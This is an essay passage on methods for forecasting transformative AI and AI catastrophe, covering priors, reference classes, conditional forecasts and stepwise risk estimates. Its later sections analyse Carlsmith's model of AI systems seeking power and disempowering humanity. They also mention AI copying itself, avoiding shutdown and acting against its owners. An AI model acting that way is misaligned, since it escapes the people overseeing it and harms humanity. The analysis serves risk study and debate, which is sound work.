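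Such arguments can still depend on a date without stating it, for instance through an assumption about speed. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" that starts from the observation that computers double in speed every two years. If AI systems take over the design work and run on the computers they design, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, and the infinite series ends after four years. The two-year figure comes from a particular period in the history of hardware. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept its pace only by using far more labour and capital. How much easy progress is left for AI systems therefore depends on when they take over the design work.

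The claim that a takeoff would end badly depends on its date in a way that is easy to miss, because preparation and control can change over time. The claim that it would be fast needs no date. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and he argued that one or the other was highly likely. In the model that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. All these figures count from an unspecified start. But if a takeoff lasts three days, a parliament has almost no time to pass a law during it. The outcome then depends on which safeguards already exist and who runs the system, and both could be very different in 2030 and 2060.

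Thorstad's own objection does not depend on a date either. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years, so most defenders of an intelligence explosion assume faster than exponential growth. He doubts that such growth can last, because good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He also points to a 1960 model in which world population became infinite in 2026.

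The semiconductor example also supports the case for an explosion. Progress continued for four decades because research effort grew as fast as the difficulty, and an owner who can copy AI researchers can increase effort very quickly. The main question is whether effort would keep outpacing difficulty, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already account for falling research productivity. The faster progress that METR reported in November 2026 counts somewhat against him, but it covers a short period, and he is disputing claims of growth sustained over several orders of magnitude.

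### Scenarios, conditional forecasts and causal forecasts

A scenario describes one path in detail. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented *AI 2027* as "one of many possible futures", and the more detail such a story contains, the less likely it is that everything in it will happen. Scenarios are good for noticing events that a table of probabilities would leave out, but they can be much more accurate on some subjects than others. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reports that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, including the development of chatbots into agents, but that the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. The consequences of transformative AI are largely political and cultural, so a forecaster's good record on capabilities is only weak support for their forecasts of those consequences.

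A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a condition holds, whereas a causal forecast estimates what difference the condition itself would make. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, shows how easily people confuse the two. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The correct answer may be yes, but only because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and might then continue. That would not show that voting for Democrats harms the economy.

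The office's figures of 4% for arrival within ten years and 2% for later arrival are conditional probabilities, so they don't show that delaying arrival beyond ten years would halve the risk. Delay would have that effect if early arrival were dangerous because nobody had time to prepare. But the same figures could arise even if the date made no difference. On the office's fast account, present methods are nearly enough to produce transformative AI. Suppose those methods happen to produce AI that is hard to control, so that catastrophe has a 4.5% chance if the fast account is true and a 1.7% chance if the slow one is, whatever the year. If transformative AI arrives within ten years, the fast account is probably true (83%), and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%. If it arrives later, the slow account is probably true (88%), and the chance is about 2%. Delay alone would not reduce the risk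 in this case, because it would not change which account is true.

Alexander's suggested remedy is to add variables. The staff could ask for the chance of catastrophe under each combination of date and account. If early and late arrival turn out equally dangerous within the fast account, and again within the slow one, then the date itself isn't affecting the risk. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask people about but easy for an AI forecaster to handle. At least one company already tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. A forecaster can still miss the variable that matters or include one that should be left out. For example, if delay would reduce the risk by giving people time to write safety rules, a comparison that holds the rules fixed will hide that benefit.

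AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems of the time on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse. Researchers there are now studying the difference using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with an election.

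Outside games, forecasters can test causal predictions against experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies. She compared the models' predictions with 3,068 results from 39 papers and found small errors across a wide range of interventions. This is encouraging for questions such as what effect a retraining scheme would have. Nobody can run a trial in which some worlds get transformative AI and others don't, so the credibility of a causal forecast about its arrival has to rest on how well forecasters do on smaller questions like these.

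### Economic effects under slow, moderate and rapid progress

The most thorough use of conditional forecasts so far is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a project involving the Forecasting Research Institute. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave a probability to each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030, then forecast the American economy under each.

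In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. The scenarios describe only capabilities, and the survey reminded respondents that regulation and social norms could delay the use of these systems. The table gives the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts.

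| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | 39% | 47% | 14% | |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Labour's share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Median household income, 2050 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 | $93,175 |

Weighting the growth forecasts of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% by the probabilities of their scenarios gives 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast, although medians don't always combine this way. A reader who thinks 14% is too low for rapid progress can raise it and keep the three growth forecasts. If rapid progress had a 50% chance and the other two scenarios kept their relative proportions, forecast growth would be about 2.8%.

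Karger and colleagues measured how much each source of uncertainty contributed to the total spread of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress contributed 0.3%. Disagreement about growth at a given level of progress contributed 16%, and nearly all the rest was individual economists' uncertainty. By contrast, the economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagreed mainly about AI, not economics. The 0.3% is so low partly because the economists expect growth to differ by only 1.3 points between slow and rapid progress, so even a large disagreement about speed barely affects their growth forecasts. Some of the 16% may also be disagreement about AI, because two economists can imagine quite different systems when they read "rapid".

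Using a model from Anthropic's research institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) calculate that American growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 in their extreme scenario. In that scenario AI actually performs almost half of today's cognitive work, while the economists were told only that AI would be able to do such work. Differences in adoption may therefore explain much of the gap between 3.3% and 15%. This fits the economists' written explanations, which most often attributed modest growth to slow and uneven adoption.

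The economists may have been too cautious. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled their answers towards past growth rates. They were also much less sure about the rapid scenario than their medians suggest. Their typical 80% interval for growth in the late 2040s under that scenario ran from 1% to 7%.

### How a deadline can create a disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists, whom the institute found through Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups finished almost as far apart as they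 began. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

Their other answers show where the disagreement lies. "Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
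| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| When AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century, and the sceptics were slightly more confident of it. Yet their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160, although they nearly agreed on the probability over a thousand years.

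The longer question covered more outcomes as well as more time, so the answers don't show that the groups disagreed only about timing. "Severe harm" included major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly nineteen times their actual answer of 0.12%. So either they expected most of the harm long after 2100, as their date of 2450 suggests, or much of their 30% consisted of harms short of an existential catastrophe. The study changed the deadline and the definition together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the higher figure.

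Even so, the answers show that a forecast of "the chance of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives" needs its own deadline. The sceptics expected centuries to pass between the arrival of powerful AI and the loss of human control, while the concerned group expected a far shorter gap. The office's 4% and 2% are therefore incomplete until its staff say how long after arrival the forecasts cover.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress on many capabilities, which dominate public argument, looked even less useful. Much of the remaining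 disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it is better evidence of why such disagreements last than of what experts in general believe.

### Whether institutions set the pace

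The method treats everything else as following from the arrival of transformative AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and regard it as transformative, but think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They argue that many AI company leaders assume superintelligence will remove these limits, while people at the other extreme treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

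Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues also ask how trials could become faster, perhaps with more testing by computer simulation. On this view, a forecaster can't give a single figure for "the benefits if transformative AI arrives in 2035" without saying what will have happened to drug regulation by then.

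If they are right, the definition of arrival matters a lot. The office counts transformative AI as having arrived only when science is moving twice as fast, so slow laboratories and approvals already make its dates later. Karger and colleagues defined their scenarios by what AI can do, so the same delays appear in the scenarios' economic effects. Anyone who combined the office's dates with the economists' growth forecasts would count the delays twice.

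The argument is stronger for benefits than for harms. A new drug has to pass trials before it helps anyone, but someone using the same knowledge to make a weapon would not wait for approval, and neither would an AI system acting against its owners' wishes. Institutions can still reduce these dangers, and Kapoor and colleagues want much more effort put into making society resilient to them. But that takes deliberate work in advance, whereas the delays for new drugs are already in place.

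## Finding a starting probability for something that has never happened

AGI has never existed and humanity has never died out, so dividing past occurrences by past years gives each a yearly probability of zero. That can't be right, because this method would have given zero for every event before it first happened. Someone who used the same method after seeing three sunrises would be certain of a fourth.

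The fact that an event has never happened is evidence against some probabilities. An event with a 5% chance each year has only about a 4% chance of not happening for 64 years, so 64 years without it are strong evidence against that figure. But an event with a 1% yearly chance has a 53% chance of not happening in that time, and one with a 0.1% yearly chance has a 94% chance. The record is therefore only weak evidence for choosing between these two probabilities, although one is ten times the other. A forecaster also needs a prior, the probability they start from before looking at detailed evidence.

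### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a prior for someone who knows nothing except the record. If an event has failed to happen in *n* trials (a trial is one opportunity, such as a year), his rule gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance in the next. The derivation needs no calculus:

1. Assume that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, as if someone had drawn it at random.
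2. Picture each trial as another random number between 0 and 1. The trial succeeds if its number is below *p*.
3. All *n* trials fail only if *p* is the smallest of the *n* + 1 numbers. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of this is 1/(*n* + 1).
4. By the same reasoning, *n* + 1 trials all fail with a chance of 1/(*n* + 2).
5. Divide the chance of *n* + 1 failures by the chance of *n* failures. The result, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), is the chance that the next trial fails too, which leaves 1/(*n* + 2) for success.

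Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the rule through "virtual" trials. The forecaster acts as though they had seen one success and one failure before the real record began.

AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Under the rule, the chance of AGI in the following year is then 1/66. The chance of failure in all sixteen years to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

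Assuming that every value of *p* is equally likely isn't neutral, because it gives half the starting weight to yearly chances above 50% and only 1% to chances below 1%. *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* points out that there is nothing special about the probability scale, and that one could equally well spread belief evenly over odds or their logarithms. Spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude, from 1 in 10,000 up to 1, would put half the weight on chances below 1%.

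### Choosing a more sensible first guess

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried Laplace's rule on AGI and rejected it. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Someone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, even though people already knew that very ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one trial. Two-year trials lower it to 83%, and one-month trials raise it to 99%.

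The same thing happens with other unprecedented events. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in the year after a second country acquired nuclear weapons in 1949. It would also have given a 50% chance that the Gherkin, a London office tower, would collapse in its first year.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects the rule so that the choice of time unit doesn't affect the result. For 64 years without success and 16 to come, the corrected rule gives 16/80, which is still 20%. The rule's main fault, which this correction doesn't fix, is that it ignores everything people knew about the difficulty of the task before they started.

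Davidson puts that knowledge back with two numbers. The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance of success in the first trial. The number of virtual successes, *v*, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to *f* as failures accumulate. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

*v* / (*v*/*f* + *n*)

The forecaster acts as though they had already seen *v*/*f* trials, of which *v* succeeded. Laplace's rule is the special case with *f* = 1/2 and *v* = 1. With *f* = 1/300 and *v* = 1, the chance that the next trial succeeds after 64 failures is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%.

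| First-trial probability (*v* = 1) | AGI within ten years, as seen in 1956 | AGI in the next year, after 64 failures | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 0.88% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 0.61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 0.27% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.09% | 1.5% |

The table shows that decades of failed attempts to build AGI, which people often cite as a reason it can't be close, are weak evidence on their own. The 64 failures cut Laplace's yearly figure from 1/2 to 1/66, but they only cut 1/1,000 to 1/1,064. Within this method, anyone who gives about 1% by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

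The other choices matter less. If *f* is 1/100, fifty failures cut the yearly chance to 1/600 with *v* = 0.1, 1/150 with *v* = 1 and 1/105 with *v* = 10. Davidson found the extremes unreasonable and preferred values between 0.5 and 1. Lowering *v* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the 4.2% to 3.6%. Counting failures from 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the 4.2% to 4.8%.

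### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which a hundred thousand people work on AI offers a better chance of success than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far as one trial. He used percentages because his uncertainty about the effort required spanned several orders of magnitude. At a steady growth rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and a faster rate means more trials a year. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year and AI by about 11%, so AI got roughly two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. This raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. The estimate rises by less than the number of trials because the past also contains more failed trials.

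He also counted each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system as a trial. Because computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, many trials lay ahead, and the central estimate rose to 15%. Part of that rise came from giving half the weight to versions of the calculation that start counting trials only once developers had roughly brain-scale computing power, which removes most of the past failures.

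Davidson's overall estimate gave a starting weight of 30% to each way of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18% by 2036.

### Choosing a reference class

Davidson took the first-trial probability from reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble the one in question. The last column below shows the result of his formula for each figure, with yearly trials from 1956 and *v* = 1.

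| Reference class | What it suggests for *f* | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50, with 1/300 as a conservative estimate | 0.5% to 12% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considered the class of ambitious technologies most relevant. He listed eleven scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out projects that failed, he chose a lower probability to allow for them. The class of transformative technologies contains perhaps two cases comparable to AGI, and possibly none. The class of mathematical conjectures has the best data of the three, but proving a theorem is the least like building AGI.

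Davidson also checked whether the method gave absurd results for other technologies. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and each gets a first-trial probability of 1/100, about one should arrive per decade. He expected fewer than half that many, which is a reason to use a lower probability. Anyone choosing a reference class can run this check by applying the same rate to every other case in the class.

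The choice changes the answer more than twentyfold within the first row alone. Epoch AI considers the reference classes and the upward adjustments for researchers and computing power the most important part of the framework. Davidson called all his arguments for *f* fairly weak but hoped that several of them together would narrow the range.

A forecaster who averages several reference classes also has to update their weights as years pass without success. Suppose the classes give values for *f* of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, and each starts with equal weight. Averaging the three forecasts for 2036 with those starting weights gives 9.5%. But 64 years of failure were unlikely if *f* was 1/10, so the weight on that value should have fallen to about 7%, and the correct average is 5.4%.

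### Past extinctions, and records that only survivors can read

For human extinction, the obvious reference class is our own past. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 3,002, about 0.03%, for the next century. We could instead use other mammals. A typical mammal species lasts very roughly a million years, which suggests *f* = 1/10,000 per century. Updating on our 3,000 centuries of survival lowers this to 1 in 13,000, or about 0.008%.

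These figures cover asteroids, supervolcanoes and other dangers that have always been present, so they put no limit on the danger from a new technology. Large mammals that encountered humans are another possible reference class. Most kinds in the Americas and Australia disappeared around or after the time people arrived, though scientists dispute how much of this was due to climate. If AI is to humans as humans were to these mammals, the starting probability is well above 50%.

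The "concerned" participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study had this comparison in mind. Neither reference class fits well, because the sloths didn't create the humans who hunted them, and the long human record contains no machine that could outthink people. A forecaster who uses one class should also show the probability the other would give, because the two results differ by far more than the formula can settle.

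The record of survival has another problem, which philosophers call observer selection. However dangerous the past was, anyone alive to examine it will find that humanity has always survived.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a natural extinction risk of 0.01% per century and one of 0.1%. The chance of surviving 3,000 centuries is 74% at the lower risk and 5% at the higher. After survival that long, ordinary updating favours the lower risk by about 15 to 1, and the forecast for the next century is 0.016%. If surviving that long is no evidence about the risk, because no observer could have seen any other outcome, the odds stay even and the forecast is 0.055%.

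Philosophers disagree about which treatment is right. John Leslie argues for ordinary updating with the example of a prisoner whose firing squad misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Critics reply that he existed before the shots, whereas people today would never have been born if humanity had died out earlier.

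Forecasters can partly avoid the dispute by using evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. Craters on the Moon show how often large asteroids come near Earth, and we can see the extinctions of other species whether or not our own ancestors were lucky. The problem is also smaller for disasters that would leave many survivors. Most possible nuclear wars would have left someone to record them, so the absence of one since 1949 is fairly ordinary evidence about the risk.

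### Giving some weight to "impossible"

Laplace's rule and Davidson's formula both imply that success will eventually come if the trials continue forever. A forecaster who thinks AGI may be impossible has to assign some probability to that and raise it after every failure, because each failure is more likely if AGI is impossible than if it is possible.

If the forecaster starts with 20% on "impossible" and uses *f* = 1/300 for the rest, the 64 failures raise that weight only to 23%, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. With *f* = 1/10, the weight on "impossible" rises to 67% and the forecast falls from 18% to 5.9%. With Laplace's *f* = 1/2, the weight rises to 94% and the forecast is only 1.1%. Someone who was very optimistic in 1956 therefore ends up with a lower forecast than someone who was moderately pessimistic, because the failures are stronger evidence of impossibility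 if success was expected quickly. Davidson took this as another reason to prefer a low first-trial probability.

The starting weight on AGI being impossible should be fairly small, since human brains show that general intelligence can exist. The public office should update its forecast in the same way. If its staff give 10% to "never" and ten years pass without transformative AI, they should raise that 10% to 19%.

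### Whether a "first trial" means anything

Many people find it implausible to model invention as a series of repeated trials. No amount of effort in ancient Greece would have produced an electric light bulb. Inventors made wires glow in the early nineteenth century, and many working designs existed by the time of Thomas Edison's commercial bulb. The chance of success was close to zero for a very long time, then rose steeply as materials and theory improved. In Davidson's basic model, by contrast, the yearly chance of AGI is highest at the start and falls from then on, so AGI was more likely in 1957 than in 1970. If the early attempts had no chance, it is hard to say which was the first that counted, or why we should use its probability to estimate the chances of later ones.

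Davidson grants that the trials are unrealistic but replies that his results don't depend on them. Setting *f* = 1/300 and *v* = 1 amounts to saying in 1956 that AGI had a 25% chance within a hundred years of research and a 50% chance within 299, which someone can believe without believing in trials. He also built models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, so that the yearly chance starts near zero and climbs. When he gave these models the same chance of AGI within a hundred years as the simple model, their yearly chances came within a factor of two of the simple model's after a few decades. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

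The models give similar answers because none of them includes an assumption about how many achievements remain, except that at least one does. Knowing the number would change the answer a lot. If three independent achievements were each still missing after 64 years, and each had Laplace's 20% chance by 2036, the chance of all three would be 0.8%. (The next section covers estimates built from steps like these.) Davidson's reply therefore works for a forecaster who can't tell how much is left to do. It is much weaker once people can track progress on the missing pieces, as they could with the light bulb by Edison's time.

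### What the prior is still good for

Davidson's 8% is out of date by his own method. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, because fewer years would remain and there would be more failures. The simple version with *f* = 1/300 gives 2.6% for the ten years from the end of 2026 to 2036. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's forecast, which assumes no deliberate slowdown, gives a 35–65% chance of reaching a similar threshold before 2028.

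The gap is so wide because Davidson left out most of what people now know. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who heard once a year only how much research and computing had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. Davidson wrote that such a prior is of little use when forecasters can measure progress towards the goal, and they now have measures such as the length of the software tasks AI can complete.

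Some of his inputs are also out of date. His cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. Whether every attempt to build AGI has failed also depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's president believes that his company has already built it.

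The prior still helps show how strong the newer evidence must be. A 2.6% chance is odds of about 1 to 37, so to reach an even chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster has to think that recent progress is about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Some will find that easy to accept, but they can no longer treat an even chance as the default starting point. The same applies to the public office. Its slow account has a hazard rate of 2% a year, more than seven times the 0.27% that *f* = 1/300 gave for 2021, so even the office's pessimists are relying on evidence about AI itself.

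Little is known about how accurate such priors are. Davidson suggested testing his method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs in practice* uses the rule to predict how many of a set of mathematical conjectures will be resolved, with checks after three, five and ten years. It also proposes a similar test for semi-informative priors.

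The method is most useful for events that give little measurable warning. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* counts 73 years without nuclear war, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 75 chance of nuclear war in the next year. If we instead used a first-year chance of 1 in 50, based on the historical frequency of all-out war between the two strongest powers, Davidson's formula would give 1 in 123. A historian who thinks 1 in 50 is wrong can substitute another figure and see how much the answer changes.

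## Building a probability from steps, and allowing for mistakes in the argument

A prior from a reference class ignores how the outcome would come about. A forecaster who knows something about that can use decomposition. This means splitting the outcome into steps that all have to happen, estimating the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying. For three steps A, B and C:

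P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The best-known use of this method on AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first made public in 2021. He estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will take power from humanity because something is wrong with their objectives. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and military strategy.

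| Step, assuming all the steps above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
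| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the steps, an adjustment he called "especially unprincipled". By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

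His first step is a forecast of a date, so a reader with a different timeline can replace it. The other five steps give a 7.9% chance of catastrophe if such systems become possible by 2070. Someone who thinks the models of late 2026 have already settled the first two steps gets 9.9% from the remaining four. But those four figures may need to change, because systems that arrive decades before 2070 leave people less time to learn how to control them.

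Small changes to the steps can change the total a lot. If every step is ten points more likely, with the last raised to certainty, the total is about 13%. If every step is ten points less likely and the last falls to 90%, it is 1.7%. The first total is more than seven times the second, yet few people could say whether they believe 40% or 50% on a question like the third step. Ten extra points also matter more on an unlikely step. Going from 40% to 50% multiplies the total by 1.25, while going from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.125. Research on the third and fifth steps, which Carlsmith considers the least likely, would therefore be especially useful.

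### How a chain of steps can give too low an answer

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 2% chance, roughly the product of six 50% chances. Trump won the nomination the next year. A single surprise doesn't show that a forecast was bad, but Yudkowsky argued the method was at fault and named the error the "multiple-stage fallacy".

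His main complaint, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. When they estimate the probability of a late stage, they picture the world as it is today instead of one in which the candidate has already passed every earlier stage.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate's support is solid and an 80% chance that it is a passing fashion. A candidate with solid support has a 90% chance of getting through each of six stages, and one with passing support has a 40% chance. The chance of getting through the first stage is therefore 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. Each success makes it more likely that the support is solid, so the chance of getting through the next stage rises. For the six stages, the chances are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%, and their product is 11%. Using 50% for every stage would give 1.6%, about a seventh of the correct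 figure.

Long lists of steps also magnify the effect of being too cautious about each one. People who know that overconfidence is common hesitate to go above 90% for anything. If the true chance of each step is 95% and a cautious forecaster writes 90%, the total after five steps is 59% instead of 77%, which is tolerable. After twenty steps it is 12% instead of 36%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites the prediction markets of late March 2016, which gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. That implied roughly an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Either figure might have sounded reckless alone, but a forecaster who refuses to use such figures can make anything look almost impossible by listing enough stages.

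Finally, some of the "required" steps may be optional. Carlsmith's fourth step requires systems to do enormous damage before they disempower humanity, but a system might gain power gradually without doing visible damage first. His chain also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to seize power, because he was estimating only one kind of catastrophe. Quoting his 5% as "the risk from AI" therefore omits the other kinds. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues more broadly that estimates built from stages are systematically too low, and uses AI takeover as an example.

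### How a story can seem too likely

Adding detail to a scenario can also raise the probability people give it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also break off that year. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although its event could happen only if the first group's did. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

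Readers can make the same mistake with a scenario such as AI 2027, because each event in it explains the next. Decomposition is a good remedy because the reader has to consider how likely each event is. But Arbital warns that people who have learned about the conjunction fallacy may be too easily impressed by a long list of steps whose probabilities multiply to almost zero.

The reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy is to list many separate routes to disaster and slightly overestimate the probability of each. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one leads to disaster. If the right figure for each is 1%, that chance is under 10%. A high total from many alternative routes therefore deserves as much suspicion as a low total from many required steps.

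### Why use steps at all

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so multiplying is not itself a mistake. The errors come from bad probability estimates and from including steps that the outcome doesn't require. A forecaster who gives 5% without showing any steps may have made the same errors, but readers can't check for them.

Separating the danger from the date helps people find where they disagree, and breaking the argument into steps helps them find where they disagree about the danger itself. Two people who both say 5% may disagree about nearly every step.

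The forecaster still chooses where to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides nearly the same argument as Carlsmith's into different steps. One of its separate claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith had included a similar requirement in his definition of the systems. If somebody gave this claim an 80% chance and added it as a seventh step, the total would fall from 5.1% to 4.1% because the requirement would be counted twice. To correct this, they would have to remove the requirement from the first step and raise that step from 65% to 81%. Dividing a step should leave the total unchanged, so forecasters can catch mistakes by checking whether it changes.

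A more demanding check is to break the opposite outcome into steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks that for advanced AI to go well, developers must find a reliable method of control, every leading company must use it, nobody may release a system without it, and it must keep working as systems improve. At 80% each, the chance of all four is 41%, which implies a 59% chance of disaster. If the same forecaster got 5% from Carlsmith's steps, at least one of the two chains is wrong. The chain for the good outcome probably treats too many conditions as necessary, because people might still contain an uncontrolled system after a company released it.

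### Giving each step a range

Single figures overstate a forecaster's certainty. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed that in some calculations they also change the answer. The paradox is that the universe looks lifeless even though it seems to have so many places where intelligent life could have begun. People expect other intelligent life largely because of calculations like the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the number of suitable planets and the chance that life begins on one.

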